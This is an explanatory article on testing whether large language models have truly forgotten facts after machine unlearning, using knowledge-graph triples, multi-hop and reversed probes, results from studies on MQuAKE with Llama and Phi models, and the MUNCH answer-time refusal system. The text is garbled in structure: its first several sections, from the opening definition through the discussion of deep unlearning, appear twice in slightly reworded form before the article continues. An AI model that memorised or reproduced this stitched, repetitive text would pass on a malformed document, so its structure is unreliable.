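# Using knowledge graphs to test whether language models have forgotten a fact

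## How a graph of facts is used to test forgetting

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer holds some chosen knowledge, without retraining it from scratch. Here the models are large language models, which learn to continue text by training on very large amounts of it. The knowledge is often a fact about a private person or material from a copyrighted book. One reason to remove it is legal. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have their personal data erased, and Choi, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Chains*, interpret the corresponding duty as extending to data embedded in a machine-learning model.

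The surest way to comply would be to delete the data and train a new model on the rest, which researchers call exact unlearning. This is too expensive for large language models, so developers use approximate unlearning instead. This is usually a short burst of further training that moves the model's weights (the numbers adjusted during training) towards the values they would have had without the data. *The Unlearning Mirage* (Shah, Huang and colleagues, 2025) says the model should behave as though it never saw the data, and as it did before on everything else. These aims conflict because aggressive methods destroy knowledge that should be kept, while gentle ones leave traces of the target.

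A few techniques recur throughout the experiments. Gradient ascent runs ordinary training in reverse, raising the loss (a measure of how badly the model predicts a text) on the material to forget. Negative preference optimisation, or NPO, treats the answers to forget as examples of bad answers and makes them less probable than they were in the original model. The task-vector method trains a copy of the model on the material to forget, then subtracts the resulting change in weights from the original model. Training on retained data is ordinary training on text that the model should keep, and is used alongside another method. Choi and colleagues found that, without it, gradient ascent and NPO ruined their models after one pass over the data.

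### Why a failed question is weak evidence

Asking a model directly about a fact is the natural way to check whether one of these methods has removed it, but the model may still reveal the fact when asked indirectly. In an example from Shah and colleagues, a model that used to name Stephen King as the author of *The Shining* now replies that it does not know, yet it may still answer "Stephen King" when asked who wrote the book whose protagonist is Jack Torrance.

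This is unsurprising given how the methods work. The material to forget usually states the fact in only one or a few wordings. *GONE* (Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong, 2026), for instance, uses only direct questions for unlearning and keeps every other kind of question for the test. Gradient ascent on a direct question and its answer lowers the probability of that answer after that question. Any effect on other wordings, or on questions that reach the fact indirectly, depends on how the model stores it.

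A refusal is even harder to interpret, because the model may have lost the fact or may have learned to decline certain questions. *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* (2026), a study of models that take images as well as text, reports that checking only whether the right answer has disappeared can miss knowledge the model still has when it refuses to answer. Such a test can also give a good score to a model that makes up an answer.

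### Triples, graphs and a small example

To search for the other routes systematically, researchers write each fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Tesla, chief executive, Elon Musk). A set of triples makes a knowledge graph, a network whose nodes are entities (people, places, organisations) and whose labelled links are relations. Each link points from subject to object. Many of the graphs in this literature come from Wikidata, a public database of such triples. Choi and colleagues use a corresponding working definition of knowledge, in which a model knows a fact if it can produce the object when given the subject and the relation.

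Suppose that a model holds four facts about an invented scientist:

- (Ada Venn, employer, Norrholm Institute)
- (Norrholm Institute, city, Tarn)
- (Ada Venn, directs, Glacier Lab)
- (Glacier Lab, part of, Norrholm Institute)

Ada Venn does not want the model to reveal where she works, so the first triple is the target fact, which the model must forget. In the graph, Ada Venn, the Glacier Lab and the Norrholm Institute form a triangle, and one further link runs from the Institute to Tarn.

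A probe is a question that a tester asks the model after unlearning to check what knowledge remains. The graph yields several probes and shows which triples each one depends on.

| Probe | Answer before unlearning | Triples needed | Sign of trouble afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where does Ada Venn work? | Norrholm Institute | the target | the same answer |
| Who works at the Norrholm Institute? | Ada Venn | the target, read backwards | the same answer |
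| In which city is Ada Venn's employer? | Tarn | the target and the Institute's city | the same answer |
| Which lab does Ada Venn direct? What is the Glacier Lab part of? | Glacier Lab; Norrholm Institute | one each, neither the target | the same answer to both |
| In which city is the Norrholm Institute? | Tarn | the Institute's city | any other answer |

Each triple that an answer requires counts as one hop. The question about the city of Ada Venn's employer is therefore a two-hop question, and the Norrholm Institute is its bridge entity, which links the two triples and is not named in the question. Asking for the city of "the Norrholm Institute, Ada Venn's employer" would reveal the forgotten fact, and the model would need only the Institute's location to answer. For this reason, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, instruct the model that writes their questions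 to leave out the bridge entity, for example by asking on which continent Louis Joseph held citizenship without mentioning France.

The two facts about the Glacier Lab are supporting facts. Neither states where Ada Venn works, but anyone who knows both can infer it. The location of the Institute is a neighbouring fact. It is close to the target in the graph, but she did not ask the model to forget it.

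Published tests follow much the same procedure. Dahal and colleagues write eight questions for each target: one direct, two paraphrases, one reversed, two that need two hops, one that needs three, and one about a fact to keep. They want to distinguish removal of the fact itself, leakage through reasoning, and damage to other knowledge. Like Shah and colleagues, they discard any question that the model could not answer before unlearning. If the model could never connect Ada Venn with Tarn, its failure to do so after unlearning would not be evidence of forgetting. Residual accuracy is the share of the remaining questions about forgotten knowledge that the model still answers correctly.

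### Consequences and premises

The idea of testing one fact through its neighbours came from knowledge editing, where researchers change a fact in a model instead of removing it. An edit might change Ada Venn's employer to the invented Halden University, in the city of Brask. The edited model should then place her employer in Brask. If it names Halden University but still answers "Tarn", it has learned the new name but not what follows from it. *MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced a set of multi-hop questions to catch this failure. In its main example, a model that learns of a new British prime minister must also change its answer about who is married to the prime minister.

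Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, define the ripple effect of an edit as the set of triples that someone would have to add, change or delete for a knowledge graph to match the world after the edit. Their tests cover facts within two links of the edited one. Some of those facts must change. For example, if the edit gives a person a new sibling, the new sibling must also have that person as a sibling. Others must stay the same, such as the person's existing siblings and the identity of the mother. Editing methods still do poorly on such tests. *SUIT* (2025) compares three methods on 100 edits about popular entities. The best scored 25.7 per cent on logical consequences, and all three scored zero on questions that start from a different entity and pass through the edited fact.

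Tests of unlearning took their method from tests of model editing, but they have no new correct answer to look for, as there is after an edit. A tester can only check that the old answer is gone, and a refusal, a false answer and nonsense all meet that condition.

Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Making LLMs Truly Forget* that editing tests check what follows from a changed fact, but when a fact must be forgotten, the facts it follows from matter too. The question about Tarn tests a consequence of the target fact, while the questions about the Glacier Lab test its premises. In *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024) named the stricter goal deep unlearning, which means that nobody can deduce the forgotten fact from the facts the model keeps.

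These tests can give different results because they differ in who does the reasoning. To answer "Tarn", the model has to combine two facts itself. The premises are still a risk if the model never combines them, because a person can ask which lab Ada Venn directs, ask what the lab belongs to, and draw the conclusion. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Wei, Niu and colleagues, 2025) gives an everyday example. A model that no longer affirms that Mount Fuji is a volcano may still affirm that the mountain has a crater at its summit and that volcanic activity forms craters.

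### Which answers count as incomplete forgetting

If the model still answers the direct question with "Norrholm Institute", forgetting has failed, unless the answer was a lucky guess. With four options, blind guessing succeeds a quarter of the time. The meaning of other replies is disputed. A model that never saw the fact might admit ignorance or guess wrongly, so neither reply settles whether the knowledge has gone. *FaithUn* (Yang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) makes the check harder to pass by unlearning with plain questions and testing with multiple-choice ones, since the options make leftover knowledge easier to reach.

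If a model answers the reversed question with "Ada Venn", it appears not to have forgotten the fact, since the graph stores both directions as the same triple. But an institute employs many people, so a model can correctly name one of her colleagues without showing whether it still knows about her. A tester who marks only "Ada Venn" as correct will count that answer as forgetting either way. Dahal and colleagues therefore score reversed questions strictly only where the relation mostly has a single answer in both directions, as "capital of" does.

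The answer "Tarn" to the two-hop question is more contentious. Yang and colleagues apply a strict rule that the model must fail any question that needs a forgotten triple and must still answer every other question that it could answer before, so "Tarn" counts as incomplete forgetting. Choi and colleagues also expect the answer to disappear, but they concede that people may debate how many hops a model should unlearn, or whether it should unlearn some multi-hop knowledge at all, because facts are so widely connected that the requirement could extend without a natural limit. Ada Venn asked the model to forget her employer, and a graph cannot show whether she also meant the city.

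There is also a technical objection. The model could reach Tarn without using the target triple, by going from Ada Venn to the Glacier Lab, then to the Institute and then to the city. Or it may have read documents that mention her and Tarn together. A correct answer therefore shows that the model can still retrieve something about her workplace, but not that the target itself survived. Shah and colleagues would reply that this hardly matters, because users and regulators care whether the protected content is inaccessible, however someone words the question, and a correct "Tarn" does narrow down her employer.

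A correct answer to only one of the two questions about the supporting facts is harmless. Correct answers to both mean, by the standard of deep unlearning, that the model has not forgotten where Ada Venn works. This is the most demanding of the criteria, and in one respect it goes beyond exact unlearning. A new model trained on every document except those that state her employer would fully meet the first demand of Shah and colleagues, because it never saw the target. But it would fail the deep test, because it would still learn from other documents that she directs the lab and that the lab belongs to the Institute. Those who favour the deep standard can answer that the person who asked for privacy cares about the inference, not the training data. That seems right to me as an account of what she wants, but meeting the standard means the model also loses a true and harmless fact.

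## How a graph of facts is used to test forgetting

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer holds some chosen knowledge, without retraining it from scratch. The models here are large language models, which learn to continue text by training on very large amounts of it. The knowledge is often a fact about a private person or material from a copyrighted book. One motive is legal, since the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have their personal data erased. Choi, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Chains*, interpret the duty to erase personal data as extending to data embedded in a machine-learning model.

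The surest way to comply is to delete the data and train a new model on what remains, which researchers call exact unlearning. This is too expensive for a large language model, so developers instead use approximate unlearning. This is usually a short period of further training that moves the model's weights (the numbers set by training) towards what they would have been without the data. In *The Unlearning Mirage*, Shah, Huang and colleagues (2025) describe two aims: the model should behave as though it never saw the data, and it should behave as before on everything else. These aims conflict because aggressive methods destroy knowledge the model should keep, while gentle ones leave traces of the target.

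A few techniques recur throughout the experiments. Gradient ascent runs ordinary training in reverse, raising the loss (a measure of how badly the model predicts a text) on the material to forget. Negative preference optimisation, or NPO, treats the answers to forget as examples of bad answers and makes them less probable than they were in the original model. The task-vector method trains a copy of the model on the material to forget, then subtracts the resulting change in weights from the original model's weights. Training on retained data, which is used alongside another method, is ordinary training on text that the model should keep. Choi and colleagues found that without it, gradient ascent and NPO wrecked their models after one pass over the data.

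### Why a failed question is weak evidence

A developer who has run one of these methods will naturally check it by asking about the fact, but a model that fails to answer a direct question may still produce the fact when asked indirectly. Shah and colleagues give the example of a model that used to name Stephen King as the author of *The Shining* and now replies that it does not know. The same model may still answer "Stephen King" when asked who wrote the book whose protagonist is Jack Torrance.

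This is unsurprising given how the methods work. The material to forget usually states the fact in only one or a few wordings. For instance, in *GONE*, Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong (2026) unlearn with direct questions only and keep every other kind for the test. Gradient ascent on a direct question and its answer lowers the probability of that answer after that question. Any effect on other wordings, or on questions that reach the fact indirectly, depends on how the model stores the fact.

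A refusal is even harder to interpret, because the model may have lost the fact or may have learned to decline that kind of question. *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* (2026), a study of models that take images as well as text, reports that a test that checks only whether the right answer has disappeared can miss knowledge the model still has when it refuses to answer. Such a test can also give a good score to a model that makes up an answer.

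### Triples, graphs and a small example

To search for the other routes systematically, researchers write each fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Tesla, chief executive, Elon Musk). A set of triples makes a knowledge graph, a network whose nodes are entities (people, places, organisations) and whose labelled links are relations. Each link points from subject to object. Many of the graphs in this literature come from Wikidata, a public database of such triples. Choi and colleagues use a matching working definition of knowledge, in which a model knows a fact if it can produce the object when given the subject and the relation.

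Suppose that a model holds four facts about an invented scientist:

- (Ada Venn, employer, Norrholm Institute)
- (Norrholm Institute, city, Tarn)
- (Ada Venn, directs, Glacier Lab)
- (Glacier Lab, part of, Norrholm Institute)

Ada Venn does not want the model to reveal where she works, so the first triple is the target fact, which the model must forget. In the graph, Ada Venn, the Glacier Lab and the Norrholm Institute form a triangle, and another link runs from the Institute to Tarn.

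A probe is a question a tester asks the model after unlearning to see what it still knows. The tester can derive several probes from the graph and see which triples are needed to answer each one.

| Probe | Answer before unlearning | Triples needed | Sign of trouble afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where does Ada Venn work? | Norrholm Institute | the target | the same answer |
| Who works at the Norrholm Institute? | Ada Venn | the target, read backwards | the same answer |
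| In which city is Ada Venn's employer? | Tarn | the target and the Institute's city | the same answer |
| Which lab does Ada Venn direct? What is the Glacier Lab part of? | Glacier Lab; Norrholm Institute | one each, neither the target | the same answer to both |
| In which city is the Norrholm Institute? | Tarn | the Institute's city | any other answer |

Each triple that an answer requires counts as one hop, so the question about the city of Ada Venn's employer is a two-hop question. The Norrholm Institute is its bridge entity because it links the two triples and the question does not name it. Asking for the city of "the Norrholm Institute, Ada Venn's employer" would reveal the forgotten fact, and the model would need only the Institute's location to answer. To avoid this, *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instructs the model that writes its questions to leave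 out the bridge entity, for example by asking on which continent Louis Joseph held citizenship without mentioning France.

The two facts about the Glacier Lab are supporting facts because anyone who knows both can infer where Ada Venn works without being told. The location of the Institute is a neighbouring fact. It is close to the target in the graph, but she did not ask the model to forget it.

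Published tests use much the same method. Dahal and colleagues write eight questions for each target: one direct, two paraphrases, one reversed, two that need two hops, one that needs three, and one about a fact the model should keep. The questions are meant to distinguish removal of the fact itself, leakage through reasoning, and damage to other knowledge. Like Shah and colleagues, they discard any question that the model could not answer before unlearning. If the model could never connect Ada Venn with Tarn, its failure to do so afterwards would not be evidence of forgetting. Residual accuracy is the share of the remaining questions about the knowledge to be forgotten that the model still answers correctly.

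### Consequences and premises

The idea of testing one fact through its neighbours came from knowledge editing, where researchers change a fact in a model instead of removing it. For example, an edit might change Ada Venn's employer to an invented Halden University in the city of Brask. The edited model should then place her employer in Brask. If it names Halden University but still answers "Tarn" when asked for the city, it has learned the new name but not what follows from it. Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023) built *MQuAKE*, a set of multi-hop questions, to catch this. Their leading example was a model that learns of a new British prime minister and must then change its answer about who is married to the prime minister.

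In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) define the ripple effect of an edit as the set of triples that someone would have to add, change or delete for a knowledge graph to match the world after the edit. Their tests cover facts within two links of the edited one. Some of those facts must change. If the edit gives a person a new sibling, for example, that sibling must also have the person as a sibling. Others must stay the same, such as who the person's mother and existing siblings are. Editing methods still do poorly on such tests. In *SUIT* (2025), which compares three methods on 100 edits about popular entities, the best scored 25.7 per cent on logical consequences. All three scored zero on questions that start from a different entity and pass through the edited fact.

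Tests of unlearning borrow their method from tests of model editing, but unlike those tests, they have no new correct answer to look for. A tester can only check that the model no longer gives the old answer, and a refusal, a false answer or nonsense would all pass.

Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, point out that editing tests check what follows from a changed fact, while unlearning also raises the question of which facts the target follows from. The question about Tarn tests a consequence of the target, and the questions about the Glacier Lab test its premises. Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, named the stricter goal deep unlearning, in which the model forgets a fact so thoroughly that nobody can deduce it from the facts the model keeps.

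These tests can give different results because they differ in who does the reasoning. To answer "Tarn", the model itself has to combine two facts. Those facts are dangerous even if the model never combines them, since a person can ask which lab Ada Venn directs and what that lab belongs to, then draw the conclusion. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Wei, Niu and colleagues, 2025) gives an everyday example. A model that no longer affirms that Mount Fuji is a volcano may still contain the facts that the mountain has a crater at its summit and that volcanic activity forms craters.

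### Which answers count as incomplete forgetting

Everyone agrees that forgetting has failed if the model still answers the direct question with "Norrholm Institute", allowing for luck, since a blind guess among four options is right a quarter of the time. People disagree about the other replies. A model that never saw the fact might reply "I don't know" or give a wrong answer, so neither reply shows whether the knowledge is gone. *FaithUn* (Yang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) makes the check harder to pass by unlearning with plain questions and testing with multiple-choice ones, because the options make leftover knowledge easier for the model to retrieve.

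The reversed question tests the same triple in the graph, so a model that answers "Ada Venn" appears not to have forgotten the fact. But an institute employs many people, so a model can correctly name one of her colleagues and reveal nothing about her. A tester who looks only for "Ada Venn" will count that answer as forgetting, even if the model still knows where she works. Dahal and colleagues deal with this by scoring reversed questions strictly only on their Wikidata facts, whose relations (such as "capital of") mostly have a single answer.

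The answer "Tarn" to the two-hop question is more contentious. Yang and colleagues adopt a strict rule that the model must fail any question that needs a forgotten triple and must still answer every other question it could answer before. Under that rule, a model that answers "Tarn" has not fully forgotten. Choi and colleagues also expect the model to lose the answer, but they concede that people may debate how many hops a model should unlearn, or whether it should unlearn some multi-hop knowledge at all, because facts are so widely connected that the loss could spread through the model. Ada Venn asked the model to forget her employer, and a graph cannot show whether she also wanted it to forget the city.

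There is also a technical objection that the model could answer "Tarn" without using the target triple. It could go from Ada Venn to the Glacier Lab, from the lab to the Institute and from there to the city, or it may have read documents that mention her and Tarn together. A correct answer therefore shows that the model can still retrieve something about her workplace, but not that the target itself survived. Shah and colleagues would probably reply that this hardly matters, because users and regulators care whether the protected content is inaccessible however the question is worded, and a correct "Tarn" does narrow down her employer.

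It is harmless for the model to correctly answer only one of the two questions about the supporting facts, but if it answers both correctly, then by the standard of deep unlearning it has not forgotten where Ada Venn works. This is the most demanding of the criteria, and in one respect it goes beyond exact unlearning. A new model trained on every document except those that state her employer would never have seen the target fact, so it would fully meet the first demand of Shah and colleagues. But it would still learn from other documents that she directs the lab and that the lab belongs to the Institute, so it would fail the deep test. Defenders of the deep standard can answer that she wants nobody to find out where she works and doesn't care what the training data contain. That is fair, but meeting their standard means removing a true and harmless fact.

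It is also not obvious which fact to remove. Forgetting either that she directs the lab or that the lab belongs to the Institute would break the inference. Wu and colleagues accept either, noting that there can be more than one smallest set of facts to remove. Wang and colleagues remove the facts in which the model has the least confidence. The inference may also be unreliable, because a lab's director can be employed by a university elsewhere. Wei and colleagues allow for this by having a judge grade how strongly the surviving facts support the target. In their example, signing executive decisions and attending board meetings are clues of differing strength that someone is a company's chief executive.

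The model should still answer "Tarn" to the neighbouring question. Any other answer is damage, and no answer can reveal incomplete forgetting. The question also helps explain a failure on the two-hop question. If the model can no longer name the city where Ada Venn's employer is, it may have forgotten either her employer or where the Institute is, and only the neighbouring question can distinguish the two.

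Researchers disagree about which facts deserve this protection. Dahal and colleagues pick facts about the same subject whose objects lie more than three links from the target's object, so that no retained fact can help anyone infer the target. By that rule Ada Venn's birthplace might qualify, but the location of the Institute would not. Yang and colleagues protect far more facts. Their rule requires a model to keep both the triple that makes the Glacier Lab part of the Norrholm Institute and the triple that makes Ada Venn its director, because neither is the target. Wu and colleagues require the model to lose at least one of the two, so a model that starts with all four facts cannot pass both tests.

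## Multi-hop questions that pass through a forgotten fact

Asking which city Ada Venn's employer is in tests whether a model that has forgotten one fact also fails to give an answer that depends on it. Choi and colleagues ran this kind of test on real facts in October 2024 and believed they were the first to do so. They took their questions from MQuAKE, which Zhong and colleagues had made to test edited models.

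### From an editing test to an unlearning test

Zhong and colleagues chose 37 common Wikidata relations by hand, kept the 20% of entities that Wikipedia articles link to most, and collected chains of two, three or four triples in which the object of each triple is the subject of the next. One chain leads from the film *WALL-E* to its creator, Andrew Stanton, then to his employer, Pixar, and then to Pixar's headquarters in Emeryville. The researchers dropped any chain containing a fact that GPT-J, an open model from 2021, could not recall. ChatGPT then wrote three questions for each chain, such as one asking in which city the employer of *WALL-E*'s creator has its headquarters.

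Edited models did badly on these questions. The editing method MEMIT inserted 96.2 per cent of the new facts into GPT-J, but the edited model answered only 7.0 per cent of the multi-hop questions correctly, compared with 40.5 per cent before any edit. Zhang, Fang and colleagues suspect in *KELE* that leftover knowledge of the old fact leads edited models to give the old answer. Unlearning tests are meant to detect this kind of leftover knowledge.

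Choi and colleagues discarded the edits and kept the original facts. They collected every distinct triple in the chains and split them into a forget set and a retain set. Marking a tenth of the triples for forgetting gave 1,046 single-hop questions to forget and 9,414 to retain. Of the retained questions, 7,322 were available for training and the rest were for validation and testing.

The multi-hop forget set contains 1,036 questions, each with at least one triple from the forget set in its chain. Another 1,964 questions use only retained triples and test for damage to knowledge the model should keep. Questions in the multi-hop forget set need 2.3 hops on average, and on average one of those hops is a triple the model should forget. The typical question therefore resembles the one about Ada Venn's employer, with one fact to forget and one to keep.

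One rule in how Choi and colleagues split the data limits what their results can show. Any triple that appears in more than two multi-hop questions goes into the retained training data, so the model never has to forget the best-connected facts. They give no reason for the rule, though without it a single fact, such as France being in Europe, could bring many questions into the forget set. The rule may suit privacy requests from private people, since few chains run through a private person's employer, but it suits famous people less well. Choi and colleagues introduce their study with Elon Musk asking a developer to remove his data, and many chains could share the triple that links Tesla to its chief executive.

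The questions themselves have a defect too. Zhong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *MQUAKE-REMASTERED*, audited MQuAKE and found 2,830 chains in its largest part, about 31 per cent of that part, for which all three of ChatGPT's questions leave out some link. One chain goes from Albert Mohler to his employer and on to the employer's religion, but the questions simply ask for Mohler's religion. A model that no longer knows where he works could still answer them, and a tester would mistake the answer for a leak. Choi and colleagues describe no check for this, so some of their multi-hop questions may not need the forgotten fact at all. (The audit's more alarming figures, of up to 76 per cent corrupted cases, concern conflicts between edits and do not affect an unlearning test.)

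### Ranking the right answer and writing it

Choi and colleagues score the models in two main ways. Probing accuracy gives a question a score of one if the model ranks the right object first among the possible objects and zero otherwise, then averages these scores across relations. ROUGE-L recall compares the model's written answer with a reference answer. It is the length of the longest sequence of words that appears in both in the same order, not necessarily side by side, divided by the length of the reference.

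Probing accuracy and ROUGE-L can give very different results for the same model. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta with eight billion weights, started with a probing accuracy of 98.1 on the multi-hop forget questions and a ROUGE-L of only 29.2. Probing only requires the right object to score higher than the alternatives, whereas ROUGE-L requires the model to write it out in the expected words. Qian and colleagues give the example of a question about the sport in which Hope Solo kept goal. The reference is "association football", so the answer "soccer" scores zero. They instead use another language model as a judge, instructed to accept any answer with the same meaning.

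A written answer can also be correct even when the model gets an earlier link wrong. Choi and colleagues asked which continent contains the country of origin of Castres Olympique, a sports team. Before unlearning, Llama gave the country as the United Kingdom instead of the expected France, but still answered "Europe", which matched the reference answer. There are few possible answers when a chain ends in a continent, so a correct one is weak evidence that the model used every link.

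Choi and colleagues do not state which objects the correct one is compared with when they measure probing accuracy, so readers cannot work out what score guessing would earn. The scores of models that unlearning had wrecked suggest that it is well above zero. One such model scored about 12 on probing even though nothing it wrote matched any reference answer.

### What the models kept

The unlearning used only single-hop facts. The main experiment covered 523 of them, 5 per cent of the total, and tested gradient ascent, NPO and direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO trains the model to prefer a reply such as "I don't know" to the answer it should forget. Each method ran both alone and with training on retained data, and scores are averages over three runs.

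For an answer the model should forget, NPO minimises the loss −log σ(−β log(p/p₀)). Here p is the current model's probability of giving the answer, p₀ is the original model's probability, σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to between 0 and 1, and β controls how sharply the loss responds. As p falls far below p₀, the loss approaches zero and training pushes p down less and less. Gradient ascent in effect minimises log p, which has no lower limit, so it keeps pushing p down. NPO should therefore damage the model less than gradient ascent does.

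In this experiment, unlearning without retained data damaged the facts to keep almost as much as the facts to forget. Gradient ascent cut Llama's single-hop probing accuracy from 99.2 to 12.1 on the facts to forget and from 98.9 to 12.4 on the facts to keep. The same two figures fell to 11.0 and 14.1 with NPO, and to 30.6 and 32.0 with DPO. A later study, *ZeroUnlearn* (2026), found the same for gradient ascent on MQuAKE facts. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 7.48 to over 1,000 for the larger of its two Llama models. A model this damaged reveals nothing about the target fact, but only because it has lost nearly all its other knowledge too.

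Adding retained data prevented the collapse. The training then minimises α × (forgetting loss) + (1 − α) × (ordinary loss on retained facts), and the weight α sets the balance. Choi and colleagues used 0.1 for Llama, which was easily damaged, and 0.4 for Phi-3.5-mini, a smaller model from Microsoft. These are Llama's scores before and after NPO with retained data:

| Questions | Probing accuracy before | Probing accuracy after | ROUGE-L before | ROUGE-L after |
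|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-hop, to forget | 99.2 | 66.8 | 58.1 | 51.2 |
| Single-hop, to keep | 98.9 | 94.4 | 60.0 | 74.0 |
| Multi-hop, through a fact to forget | 98.1 | 90.0 | 29.2 | 29.1 |
| Multi-hop, to keep | 98.3 | 95.4 | 28.0 | 34.5 |

Probing accuracy fell by 32.4 points on the facts but by only 8.1 points on the multi-hop questions that pass through them, and ROUGE-L on those questions did not change. Choi and colleagues conclude that existing methods can remove single-hop facts but have difficulty extending the effect to multi-hop knowledge.

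Multi-hop accuracy also fell by 2.9 points on retained questions, which the model should still answer. Only about 5 of the 8.1 points lost on questions that pass through a forgotten fact therefore reflect forgetting of the targets. ROUGE-L rose by 6.5 points on retained multi-hop questions, perhaps because training on short factual answers taught the model to answer in the expected form. It stayed at 29.1 on questions that pass through a forgotten fact, so forgetting probably cancelled a gain of about 6 points there. On both measures, forgetting spread only slightly to the multi-hop questions.

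Llama also failed to forget many of the facts. After unlearning, it still ranked the right object first for two-thirds of the single-hop facts that it should have lost. A model that can still name Ada Venn's employer can be expected to name the city too. Accuracy on multi-hop questions whose target triple the model now gets wrong would be more informative, but Choi and colleagues do not report it. Partial forgetting cannot be the whole explanation, though, because multi-hop accuracy ended 23 points above single-hop accuracy. This implies that the model reached many answers without the target triple, perhaps by linking *WALL-E* directly to Pixar.

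Phi's results are odder, because its accuracy on multi-hop questions that depend on the forgotten facts rose after unlearning. Under NPO with retained data, its single-hop accuracy on the facts to forget fell from 89.1 to 36.6, a much larger drop than Llama's, while its multi-hop accuracy rose from 81.4 to 88.5. Under DPO, its multi-hop accuracy rose to 91.1. Accuracy on the retained multi-hop questions rose by about as much or more, from 81.5 to 90.2 under NPO and to 95.1 under DPO. Choi and colleagues suggest that Phi had seen too little of this material beforehand, so the retained data taught it something new.

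ROUGE-L scores give the opposite impression. Under NPO, Phi's score on the multi-hop forget questions roughly halved, from 52.6 to 26.9, but its score on retained multi-hop questions also fell, from 53.8 to 31.9, so most of the drop came from general damage to the model. A tester who saw only the first score might report a success. After DPO, Phi still ranked the right object first for 81.1 per cent of the single-hop facts it was supposed to keep, but its ROUGE-L score on them fell from 81.2 to 28.9. DPO trained the model to decline some questions, and it apparently began to decline others whose answers it could still rank first. A test based on written answers would count those refusals as lost knowledge.

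Choi and colleagues also varied the number of facts to forget. For Llama under NPO with retained data, multi-hop accuracy on the forget questions was 92.3 after unlearning 104 facts, 90.0 after 523 and 79.6 after 1,046. Accuracy on the retained multi-hop questions also fell, from 96.7 to 95.4 to 84.1, so the gap between the two stayed at 4 to 5 points. Choi and colleagues conclude that the larger runs damaged broader knowledge and did not improve multi-hop forgetting. Llama's average on eight standard tests of general ability fell only from 64.7 before unlearning to 61.8 after the largest run, so those tests would hardly have revealed the damage.

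### What a later test changed

Qian and colleagues returned to MQuAKE in August 2026 with the same Llama model, two larger models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family and six unlearning methods. They wrote new questions and tuned the settings separately for each pair of model and method to avoid collapse. Their measure, forget quality, is one minus the ratio of accuracy after unlearning to accuracy before, so 100 per cent means that the model no longer answered any question correctly and zero means that its accuracy did not change.

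Like Choi and colleagues, they found that NPO on Llama produced weaker forgetting on two-hop chains than on single facts. Forget quality was 71.9 per cent on single facts and 60.6 per cent on two-hop chains, while Choi and colleagues' probing figures give about 33 and 8 per cent by the same formula. The two sets of figures are not exactly comparable, because one comes from rankings and the other from judged answers, but the later test shows far more forgetting and a much narrower gap between single facts and two-hop chains.

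Gradient ascent on the same model reverses the order, with 72.0 per cent on single facts and 82.8 per cent on chains. Across all 18 pairs of model and method, chains held up better than single facts in ten and worse in eight. Multi-hop knowledge therefore does not consistently outlast single facts, at least with current methods. A model can also fail a chain without having forgotten the target fact, because a method that weakens its ability to combine facts will make it fail chains of every kind. A tester can rule that out only with chains built from retained facts, as Choi and colleagues did. Qian and colleagues instead measured reasoning on a separate general test.

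Llama also showed a strange improvement like Phi's. One of the six methods, which shifts the model's attention away from important words in the material to forget, gave Llama a forget quality of minus 16.3 per cent on chains, meaning that it answered those questions more accurately after unlearning than before.

### MUNCH, or refusing at answer time

Having found that the methods leave multi-hop answers in place, Choi and colleagues proposed to block the answers instead. Their system, MUNCH, surrounds an unlearned model with a checking procedure:

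1. GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, splits the question into single-hop questions. The city of Ada Venn's employer would become "Who is Ada Venn's employer?" and "In which city is that organisation?"
2. The original model, from before unlearning, answers each part.
3. The unlearned model reads each answer, and the system measures how improbable that model finds it (the negative log-likelihood).
4. If any answer is more improbable than a set threshold, the system replies that it does not know. Otherwise it gives the answer to the last part.

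The idea relies on a side effect of unlearning, which can leave an answer at the top of the ranking while greatly lowering its probability. The threshold detects this drop. After unlearning with NPO, Llama still ranked the right object first for two-thirds of the facts, but its language-modelling loss on those facts rose from 0.6 to 8.8, compared with a rise from 0.6 to 2.9 on retained facts. Choi and colleagues set the threshold by comparing uncertainty scores on the forget set with scores on retained validation questions.

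MUNCH also keeps a store of the forgotten facts. If part of the question closely matches a stored fact, the system skips calculating the uncertainty score. Choi and colleagues do not report how often the system relies on the store and how often it relies on the score.

On Llama after NPO with retained data, MUNCH cut accuracy from 90.0 to 7.4 on multi-hop questions that pass through a forgotten fact. It also cut accuracy from 95.4 to 86.2 on the multi-hop questions to keep. MUNCH refuses to answer if any part of a question is doubtful, so each hop adds a chance of a false alarm. If each part had the same independent chance, a rate of about 4 per cent would account for the loss on questions averaging 2.4 hops, and the loss would be greater on longer chains. The loss also varied with the size of the forget set. With 1,046 facts to forget, accuracy on the questions to keep fell from 84.1 to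 67.3.

A simpler system did nearly as well. Zhong and colleagues built MeLLo for editing. It leaves the model unchanged, keeps the new facts in an outside list, splits each question into parts and checks each provisional answer against the list. Choi and colleagues adapted it to refuse whenever an answer matched a fact to forget. Without any unlearning, it reduced Llama's multi-hop accuracy from 98.1 to 17.5, while accuracy on the questions to keep was 84.8. MUNCH blocks more, but in the largest run its accuracy on the questions to keep was 17 points lower. Much of the benefit evidently comes from splitting the question and checking a list, which any developer could do without changing the model's weights.

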